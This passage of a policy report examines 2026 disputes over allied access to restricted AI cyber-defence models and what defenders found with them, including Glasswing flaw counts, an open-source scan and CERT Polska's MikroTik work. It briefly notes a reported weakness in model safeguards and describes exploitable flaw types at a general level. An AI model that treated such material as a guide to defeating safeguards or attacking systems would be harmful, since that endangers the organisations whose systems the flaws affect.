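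The nuclear comparison omits the models' defensive uses. Unlike withholding a warhead, withholding Mythos from an ally might leave the ally's hospitals with unrepaired software. Even a temporary ban harms defenders, because they lose the same two weeks. Axios reported that the removal of the models had set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

The argument about rivals is persuasive, but extending it to allies requires showing that allied organisations are more likely than American ones to let the model or its findings leak to an adversary, or that there is too little computing power to serve them as well. The government has made both claims at different times, the first about particular partners and the second about expansion in general. Neither claim justifies excluding every foreign national, and checking each foreign applicant individually would address the first.

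### Anthropic's objection

Part of Anthropic's complaint in June was that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. If those results are right, the ban did not keep the ability described in the report away from China. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

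Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and the government has not published an assessment to compare them with. The tests also do not fully address the worry that someone might find a more serious weakness later. Anthropic had said at the launch that no developer could make a model fully resistant, and that it expected someone would eventually find a method that broadly defeated the safeguards. Unlike the government, it concluded that a narrow finding could not justify recalling a model, because by that standard no developer could release anything new. According to Axios, the administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

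Anthropic's complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss. It wanted blocking decisions to follow a transparent process set by law and "grounded in technical facts". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

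Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for all. Secrecy is justified when publishing a letter would reveal how to defeat a safeguard, but that is a poor reason to withhold the criteria by which a friendly country's bank or cyber agency could qualify. Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

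More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly protested that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### From export licences to trusted partners

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, set out a milder, voluntary procedure. Developers may show a frontier model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. OpenAI followed a version of this procedure on 26 June when, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not think the process was optimal.

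Kessler explained in July what might happen to a developer that declined, saying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. That month a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials gave no formal approvals but developers seldom went against their wishes.

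Allies had no clear place in this arrangement. Before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a policy that had swung between export controls and wider allied access through Glasswing. US agencies were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. This gives the government its own reason to care who else has Mythos, because the NSA can no longer use a flaw once an ally finds and patches it. There is no public evidence that this affected any decision on access, but allies have reason to wonder whether it did.

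The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that by September companies were competing for a place on the list of trusted partners, and that nobody outside the administration seemed to know the rules for joining. If American companies with offices in Washington could not find out how to qualify, a foreign defender such as a utility in Portugal was unlikely to find out either.

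The government then extended its control to evaluation access. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reported on 25 September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". UK AISI had worked with both developers for years and had tested Fable 5 before its launch. If the earlier concern was that foreign users might use the models for attacks, it is hard to see how that concern applied to a friendly government's safety testers.

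The administration reversed this request within about two weeks. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident about the latest generation of models, but that anyone who depends on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

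In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's recently renamed testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) carries the story and adds that the centre has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Kessler had named this centre as the source of the government's risk assessments, so a foreign government would now have little published research to help it check the reasoning behind a future ban.

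On 3 December US officials met six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to set dates under a voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones, which include hiring an external auditor by the end of December and adopting minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of the milestones deals with access for allies.

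### What an ally can rely on in December 2026

The licence requirement imposed in June no longer applies. A foreign company that Anthropic approves can use Mythos 5.2, as Data Ingenious in India says it does, and anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can buy the general release. UK AISI has regained its testing access. Foreign access is better than it was in June, when the government barred even Canadian and British employees of American companies from access.

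Foreign access arrangements rest on decisions that the US government can reverse quickly. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the June controls, and it could send a similar letter about a newer model. The June order took effect at once, and foreign customers received no warning and no reason they could contest. They could challenge it only in an American court, where a case would take longer than the ban lasted. The British arrangement depends on goodwill between two governments and covers only evaluation access. The US government also helps review every application to the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme, so it can influence a decision without issuing an order.

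Defenders can partly prepare for a ban. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to identify which of their systems use the restricted models, including through other companies' products, and to arrange a replacement. Anthropic's older models worked throughout the June shutdown, so a bank that had prepared could have moved its routine scanning to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. It would still have lost the restricted models for harder work, such as testing whether several flaws combine into an attack, until the ban ended.

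## How have governments and industry bodies abroad pressed for access, and what did they get?

Financial supervisors were among the first officials abroad to ask for Mythos in public. They worry about a model that is good at finding old flaws because many banks run on old software. On 20 April 2026, about two weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive said that everyone was trying to get access, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026). Starling Insights relayed that senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no financial institution there that had gained access.

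### Central banks and finance ministers

Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, gave the speech *Already here, not yet everywhere* (Nagel, 2026), on AI and the economy, at a conference in Rome on 21 April. Discussing Mythos, he told the conference that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misuse.

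Nagel's reason was partly commercial. A bank that scans its code with Mythos may repair flaws more cheaply than its rivals and can tell large customers it has done so. In April it was too early to know whether the American banks had gained business this way. The security argument does not depend on such gains, because a bank with unrepaired flaws is exposed whatever its competitors do. Nagel's two aims conflict somewhat, because each additional institution with the model is another place from which someone could misuse it. The word "relevant" also does not settle which institutions should get access.

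Eight days later Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, made a more practical proposal. *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026) reported an interview in which he urged the European Commission and European governments to send an official request to the company, "or rather the United States". He was right to correct himself, since persuading Anthropic alone would not have been enough. At around that time, the White House was opposing the company's plan to admit about 70 more organisations.

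Banks had told Theurer that they understood the threat but could not test which of their vulnerabilities the model would find. He feared that companies without the technology might come to depend on state help. Canepa mentions a survey that found financial authorities lagged far behind the firms they oversee in adopting AI, so a supervisor might struggle to check what a bank reported even if the bank had the model.

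Others in European finance were less worried. Several supervisors told Reuters they were not overly concerned and were following the matter through their existing cyber resilience rules. The Association of German Banks (BdB) told S&P Global that banks were already well prepared and were continuously strengthening their defences. Deutsche Bank would not comment on individual models, and UBS and Standard Chartered declined to comment. These refusals are weak evidence about what the banks wanted, because a bank that publicly asks for a tool that finds flaws invites questions about its own.

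Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned in April that immediate, broad access to Mythos could pose a systemic risk to Swiss banks, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The concern was that the model's findings could overwhelm the teams that handle security incidents. A bank that receives a thousand reports in a week and can repair only fifty flaws has a long list of known weaknesses that it must keep secret. But the flaws exist whether or not the bank has looked for them, and attackers with a similar model would find them too. FINMA's warning is therefore a better argument for giving banks access gradually, and for hiring people to do the repairs, than for denying banks access.

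The Eurogroup of eurozone finance ministers discussed Mythos in Brussels on 4 May. The ministers were pressing Anthropic to give European companies access to the model so that they would not be exposed to attacks or fall behind American competitors, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, called for a European response that would secure access for companies and protect them. The European economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and risks. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that Brussels was understood to be seeking a way for European banks and companies to test their resilience with the model.

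The meeting ended without an agreement on access. Besides Anthropic's choice of partners, the ministers had a grievance with the US government, which was using Mythos while opposing its wider distribution. Besides the National Security Agency, the US Treasury wanted the model so it could find flaws in its own systems.

Later in May, Anthropic reached an arrangement with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the world's financial system for the G20 governments. The company was to brief the board's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, on the threats that Mythos could pose to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Regulators can learn from such a briefing what kinds of attack to expect, but a bank in Madrid can't learn from it which of its own programs contain the flaws, so the arrangement met only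 part of what Theurer had asked for.

### Did European banks get Mythos?

In April, one of Reuters' sources expected European banks to get access within days, while another thought security checks might make the rollout take weeks.

In late May, Bailey said that British banks were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In an interview carried by iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*, he said that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but that the matter had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration". He could not explain why the process differed between companies.

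By mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, most of them the British operations of American lenders. Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, attributes this to Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a finance ministry-appointed "AI champion" for the sector. A week earlier, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said that big British lenders still had no date for access. Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States and was coordinating with the US government on the rest.

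Press reports since then have named no large British or euro-area bank that uses Mythos. Some may have access but prefer not to announce it. Since October, any bank has been able to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Euroclear and Swift, which reportedly joined Glasswing in June, are the best-known exceptions in European finance. Both connect banks, so a repair to their systems protects many institutions, but neither has much reason to examine the software inside individual banks.

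Darktrace, a British security company, defended the temporary limits on Mythos, saying they were about safety and not about shutting out the UK (Koopman, *Darktrace*, 7 July 2026). Safety may well explain why access stopped in June, but it is a less convincing explanation for why approved American organisations later had Mythos 5 back while a large British bank had no date for access.

### OpenAI's offer to banks and NATO

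OpenAI supplied British banks much sooner. FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* (2026) reported on 2 June that the company had given nine major UK banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, then its specialised security model. NatWest and Santander already had the model under existing agreements. According to DIGIT, OpenAI also offered access to financial organisations in the EU, Japan and Canada.

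UK AISI had found that GPT-5.5 Cyber and the first Mythos model performed similarly in simulated tasks. Simulated attacks differ from attacks on a bank's own mix of old and new code, but the result suggests that in early June a British bank with OpenAI's model had most of what it was asking Anthropic for. Anthropic released Mythos 5 a week later, which made the comparison out of date.

The offer came a week after Bailey's complaint, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*, but this does not prove that the complaint prompted it. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now holds a senior post at OpenAI, told the BBC that Bailey had not approached him directly. Osborne said that OpenAI did not want to keep the model to itself, but would keep it restricted because such tools "need to be in the hands of the right people", according to Retail Banker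 International. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act quickly, because its main competitor could not serve some customers.

It is still unclear why OpenAI could supply British banks while Anthropic could not. Anthropic was in open conflict with parts of the US government that spring, and OpenAI was not. But OpenAI's freedom also had limits, as the restricted release of GPT-5.6 showed later in June.

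OpenAI gave NATO access to its cybersecurity AI in November. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO staff had built and deployed AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* says the arrangement is part of Daybreak and covers finding flaws, analysing threats and responding to incidents. NATO reportedly joined Project Glasswing in June, so it now has a relationship with both leading American developers.

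NATO is an unusually attractive customer. Its annual spending on cyber defence has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States is a member, so Washington has less reason to fear that American tools will end up with an opponent. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cybersecurity, explained the urgency by saying that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack could once be years, and that AI might cut it to hours or minutes.

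NATO's access does not automatically extend to its members or partners. Ukraine took part in the alliance's Cyber Coalition 2026 exercise, with about 1,300 participants from 29 NATO countries and partner states, but joining an exercise does not give Ukraine's ministries the right to scan their own systems with NATO's tools. Before the Ankara summit in July, the Estonian cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that any capability available to adversaries is also available to allies if they move first. Stanciuc, who reported her remark, also described allies pressing for models that they could not have without American consent, so moving first was not entirely up to them.

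### ENISA's negotiations

The European Union lobbied for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access and negotiated for more than three months. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU agency with access. Anthropic announced its larger June expansion two days after the date Bloomberg's sources gave for the offer.

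The offer began months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The article does not describe the points in dispute, but the type and scope of access would affect what ENISA could do with the model. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates, and it does not run Europe's hospitals or power grids, so access limited to its own systems would protect very little. Access to evaluate the model would let it warn 27 governments about what the model can do. To find flaws in Europe's public services, ENISA would need permission to examine other organizations' software, and Anthropic would have to decide how widely the agency could share the results.

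Then the US order of 12 June interrupted the talks. Constantin described ENISA as cut off, but Bloomberg later reported that the two sides were still negotiating when the restrictions arrived, so ENISA may have lost an offer of access rather than access it was already using. The Commission responded to the restrictions by calling security a shared problem and warning that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

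The export restrictions ended on 30 June, but access to Mythos remained uncertain for foreign institutions, including ENISA. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, as AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) also reported. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted the delay from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. The delay was five months from the first preview in April.

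By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the Commission said ENISA would not have access to it. Access to the older model was still worth having because it can find real flaws, but it is less useful for showing defenders what attackers may soon be able to do. ENISA would also have to negotiate again for each successor unless its agreement covered them. Regnier's word "testing" leaves open whether ENISA could use the model for day-to-day defence. In October, Anthropic said it would move Glasswing members to the top tier of its new programme, which covers later models. This may have improved ENISA's position.

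### UK AISI and Mythos 5.1

Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos at first, an advantage the EU lacked. In a letter of 15 April, the British government reported that UK AISI's tests had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The institute could therefore give British ministers its own findings, while euro-area ministers relied on briefings.

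In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Similar American organisations reportedly did get access. ECO's Portuguese report *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* quotes a British government source who said that national security officials were worried and feared the institute might no longer receive the latest models. The Cabinet Office said publicly that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just the week before.

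Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 because the US administration asked it to. Minval Politika, relaying the Financial Times, describes this as unconfirmed, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company had said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Later in September, the White House asked to review new models before the institute tested them, which makes the suspicion more plausible without confirming it. But OpenAI was still able to give the institute Astra, which would be odd if the administration had a settled policy against British testing at the start of September.

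The exclusion did not last. After Washington's reversal in October, the institute examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

### Requests and offers outside Europe

Some countries outside Europe gained access with less public argument. Japan, Canada, Australia, India and South Korea are all on the reported list of countries that joined Glasswing in June. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5 Cyber to financial organisations in Japan and Canada. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, joined the authorities monitoring the risks of Mythos in the spring, but monitoring is not a request for access, and there is no sign that it earned Australia its place. Nasscom, an Indian industry body, argued India's case to Anthropic.

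Poorer countries have fewer ways to make such a case. A country with no global software industry, no testing institute and few customers for American AI has little to offer a developer, which may be one reason the reported June list leaves out Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Bailey raised a related problem at the end of August in a letter to finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, whose members include Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. He warned that many countries have no arrangements for controlling how advanced AI models enter use, and he wanted governments to give priority to the safe and responsible release of models worldwide, according to TVN24's *AI zwiększa ryzyko cyberataków. Ostrzeżenie dla światowych finansów*.

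Bailey had given the underlying reason in a July speech: no country can isolate itself when its systems are connected to everyone else's. A payment from London to Jakarta, for example, passes through computers at both ends. This is a good reason for rich countries to care about access for poor ones, but a letter to finance ministers does not give anyone access to the model.

### Which kinds of pressure worked?

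Public demands probably helped the EU somewhat. Ministers and central bankers complained publicly in April and May, and Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May. But the company was then preparing to admit about 150 organisations, many of which may have joined without any public campaign. The clearest evidence against relying on publicity comes from the banks, whose supervisors spoke out earliest and most often. Large British lenders still had no date for access in July.

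Market size seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Britain's institute was testing Mythos in April, while the EU's agency waited until September, even though the EU has about 450 million people and Britain has fewer than 70 million. A large market could matter if its government threatened to close it to a developer, but closing the EU market would cut European defenders off from the models they already had.

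European law allows regulators to demand access to a model for evaluation, but not for operational use. According to Agence Europe, Cuerpo named the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, among the tools Europe could use to obtain the technology. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers were due to apply from August 2026. ENISA received Mythos 5 the following month, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" rather than a legal demand. The Act does not entitle a European bank to buy a model that its developer does not want to sell.

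A European legal demand could also conflict with American law. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to provide a model that the US government had forbidden it to export, the company could not obey both. Its headquarters, staff and much of its computing power are in the United States, so it would most likely obey the US government, as it did within hours in June.

Britain is considering a different use of regulation. In July, Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds and the finance ministry's other adviser on the subject, suggested that the government could designate AI companies as "critical" providers to the financial sector. Financial regulators would then oversee them, as they were about to oversee four American cloud companies. Designation is meant to make banks' existing suppliers more transparent and resilient. It would give regulators a reason to ask how a bank would cope if it suddenly lost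 access to a model, but it would not oblige Anthropic to accept the bank as a customer.

Offering expertise in testing has worked best for gaining evaluation access. UK AISI looks for weaknesses that a developer would want to fix before release, as it did with Fable 5, which probably explains why it was testing Mythos months before ENISA. This expertise did not prevent the exclusion in September, and there is no sign that it helped British banks. A country that wanted to copy this approach would need to hire specialists and build up a record, which takes years.

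Theurer's idea of approaching the US government directly looks better now than it did in April. The US government imposed the restrictions that mattered most, and it also dropped its demand to review models before British testers saw them. Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States, though, so what worked for it in October might not work for Portugal or Kenya.

Operational access came fastest from a rival supplier. Nine British banks had a comparable model from OpenAI within about a week of Bailey's complaint about Anthropic. A bank that can choose between suppliers also depends less on either company's selection rules. But both companies are American, and the US government has asked each of them to limit a release, so switching between them does not protect a bank from that government's decisions.

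Rees therefore urged Britain to build its own AI capabilities and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank, is among several European institutions helping the French developer Mistral build a counterpart to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Even before such a model can replace Mythos, it could strengthen European buyers' position in their next negotiation, because an American developer that refused them access would risk losing them as customers.

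## What have defenders found with these models?

The first Glasswing members were scanning their code with Mythos while European banks and ministries were still asking for access. They found a great many flaws, but a company that scans its code with any good AI model for the first time will probably find flaws it had missed. Restricted access is valuable only for the flaws a defender would not have found with a model anyone can buy. Most of the published results give only the total number of flaws found, so they do not show whether other defenders need Mythos.

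### Project Glasswing's count

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. These are the top two of the four grades security specialists normally use. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an American company that runs and protects much of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. It rated 400 of them high or critical, and its security team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

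The partners mostly counted flaws in their own software, and Anthropic withheld most details to give users time to install patches, so outsiders can't check the total. Anthropic also chose which partners to quote, and a partner with disappointing results was less likely to appear in its announcement. The tenfold increase is hard to interpret without knowing how much the partners had searched before. They had free credits and a new reason to search, and a company that used ten times as many human testers would also find more flaws.

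It is also unclear whose findings the 10,000 includes. In its May update, Anthropic credited the total to itself and its partners in one place and to the partners alone in another. In June, it again credited the partners alone. If the first version is right, the total includes flaws from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, and the partners found only some of them.

Partners have also used Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. At one partner bank, it helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Nobody has reported whether an ordinary model would have detected the same warning signs.

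### The open-source scan

Anthropic has published much more about its scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then reviewed some of those 6,202. The table shows how far these had progressed by 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
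|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had examined them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed a real vulnerability | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of the flaws they examined were real, which is a high rate for automated scanning. Only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them, and another 28% were real but less serious. Maintainers use severity to decide what to repair first, so a model that overrates flaws can lead them to fix the wrong ones first. Anthropic has not reported whether the partners' 10,000 flaws went through a similar review. If they did not, and the same share held up, about 6,200 would be real and as serious as rated.

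Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate from the reviewed reports to all 6,202 and calculated that the scan was on track to yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. The calculation is sound if the reviewed reports are typical of the rest, but Anthropic did not explain how it picked them. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the rate will be lower among the remaining 4,450.

One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Devices use such libraries to check certificates, which prove that a website belongs to a particular bank, for example. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge a certificate and run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. wolfSSL's developers have since patched the flaw. A single flaw like this can matter more than a thousand minor ones, which is another reason not to judge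 the programme by the number of flaws found.

Maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Across all severities, 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects had a patch, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

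Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some patches appear without a public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. All three are plausible, and the first two should matter less with time. Reviewers had confirmed most of the flaws they checked, so the low number is not evidence that the flaws were imaginary, but finding them doesn't make anyone safer until they are patched.

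According to Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, the outside security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 of the vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Glasswing's 23,000 findings had led to 126 published entries, and attackers had used one of those.

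The other 125 flaws may still matter. Glasswing is meant to help defenders find and patch flaws before attackers notice them, in which case nobody attacks them. Among flaws that attackers do use, only half see their first confirmed attack within 80 days of publication, so some of those published in June had hardly had time to be attacked. The potential harm seems considerable. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reported that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

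### What maintainers see

Maintainers who receive reports from the public have fared worse. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large part of internet traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70. In the past 12 months, the project received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Showing that a suspected flaw can't be exploited often takes OpenSSL's engineers longer than confirming a real one.

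The one-in-ten and nine-in-ten rates measure different things. Anyone can send OpenSSL a report, using any tool and with any level of skill, and several people may report the same flaw. Anthropic's reviewers examined the output of one strong model that specialists had set up for the purpose. The comparison suggests that what a maintainer receives depends heavily on who runs the model and what they check before reporting a flaw. A programme that gave many more organisations access without expecting them to check their findings could make the maintainers' problem worse.

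The quality of bug reports has improved. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations, stopped paying for bug reports early in 2026 because people were sending in AI-written nonsense. By October he was describing large numbers of good reports. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he called AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. For example, a program may crash on strange input without giving an attacker anything useful. Each report still takes him hours or days to assess, and few come with a fix.

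Duplicate reports are another problem. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, described the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. This matters for deciding who should get access next, because an organisation that scans Linux after dozens of others will mostly find the same flaws, while one that scans a national tax system may be the first to look there.

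### What European agencies found

ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's own institutions, jointly reviewed 27 software projects that European bodies use. They used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for OpenAI's coding assistant. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as real, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*. That is 84 confirmed issues, or about three per project.

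The maintainers' assessments are good evidence because maintainers know the code best and gain nothing by confirming a false report, whereas Anthropic carried out or paid for much of the checking in its own scan. But the 95% covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed, and Help Net Security doesn't report how many were still waiting or how many the agencies had already discarded. If analysts removed weak findings before sending the rest, the 95% reflects their screening as well as the models' accuracy.

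Help Net Security's account also does not break the errors down by severity or explain how the agencies chose the projects. Eighty-four small errors in obscure tools would matter much less than a few serious ones in software that every ministry uses. The account does not name all the models either. They could include Mythos 5, which ENISA was testing by September, or models on general sale, so the result can't be credited to restricted access.

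ENISA used an OpenAI model under Daybreak to find four flaws. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that one was high-risk, with a score of 8.8 out of 10. It was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program did not check whether someone had already used a link for activating or recovering an account, so an attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account. Developers have fixed all four.

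A careful human reviewer might have caught this familiar kind of mistake, but apparently nobody had. An American software company has little reason to spend its credits on a European vulnerability database, while ENISA has a very good reason to. The EU received access to OpenAI's tools in July, after months of trying to obtain it.

The most detailed case is from Poland. CERT Polska, which handles computer security incidents in the country, announced on 5 September that it had identified six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik (*Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited*, 2026). It described three of the flaws in detail and scored them 9.2, 9.2 and 8.8. An attacker who combined two of the six could take full control of a router without a password if the router accepted remote logins from the internet.

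CERT Polska had access to two OpenAI models, the restricted security model GPT-5.5-Cyber and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, through a programme for government agencies. Its researchers built an isolated laboratory with MikroTik machines and collected documentation about the system. AI agents then set up and restored machines, compared software versions, read the code and wrote scripts to test suspected flaws. One method that worked particularly well was to have the agents describe a connection as a series of stages and check what happened when a stage was skipped, repeated or taken out of order. One of the six flaws is of this type and allowed a router to move past the login stage although the user had never logged in.

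The models needed more than a single instruction to do this. The researchers chose where to look, confirmed every suspected flaw on a real system, and then repeated the test on a clean machine. They reported that the most laborious parts were preparing background information, building a safe laboratory, choosing directions and weeding out false conclusions. The models made the analysis much faster but did not replace any of these steps.

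The announcement attributed the discovery of the flaws to the team's work with the two models, but a later analysis complicates this account for one of the most serious flaws. MikroTik released its patches on 3 September, and attackers had been breaking into routers since at least the day before. *MikroTrick* (2026) reports that CERT Polska's researchers compared the old and new versions and noticed a change unrelated to the flaws they had reported. They matched it with suspicious entries from users' router logs and identified the second half of the attack within an hour. The attackers had found that flaw first, and MikroTik seems to have known at least something about the attacks.

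The case still counts in favour of foreign access. CERT Polska had already reported other flaws to MikroTik, and its knowledge of the system helped it explain the attack quickly and warn users. The flaws were serious, since the US government added three of them to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026) and its updates. The warning also mattered outside Poland. Network World's *MikroTik patches flaws currently being exploited to take over routers* reported that more than 122,500 MikroTik devices accepted remote logins from the internet, with the largest numbers in Brazil, the United States and Indonesia.

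The European results show that public agencies outside the United States can use these models competently. The agencies found real flaws, reported them privately and got them fixed, in software that the big American partners might have examined much later or not at all. The results do not show that the agencies needed a restricted model. CERT Polska used one restricted and one general model and did not report which model helped find which flaw.

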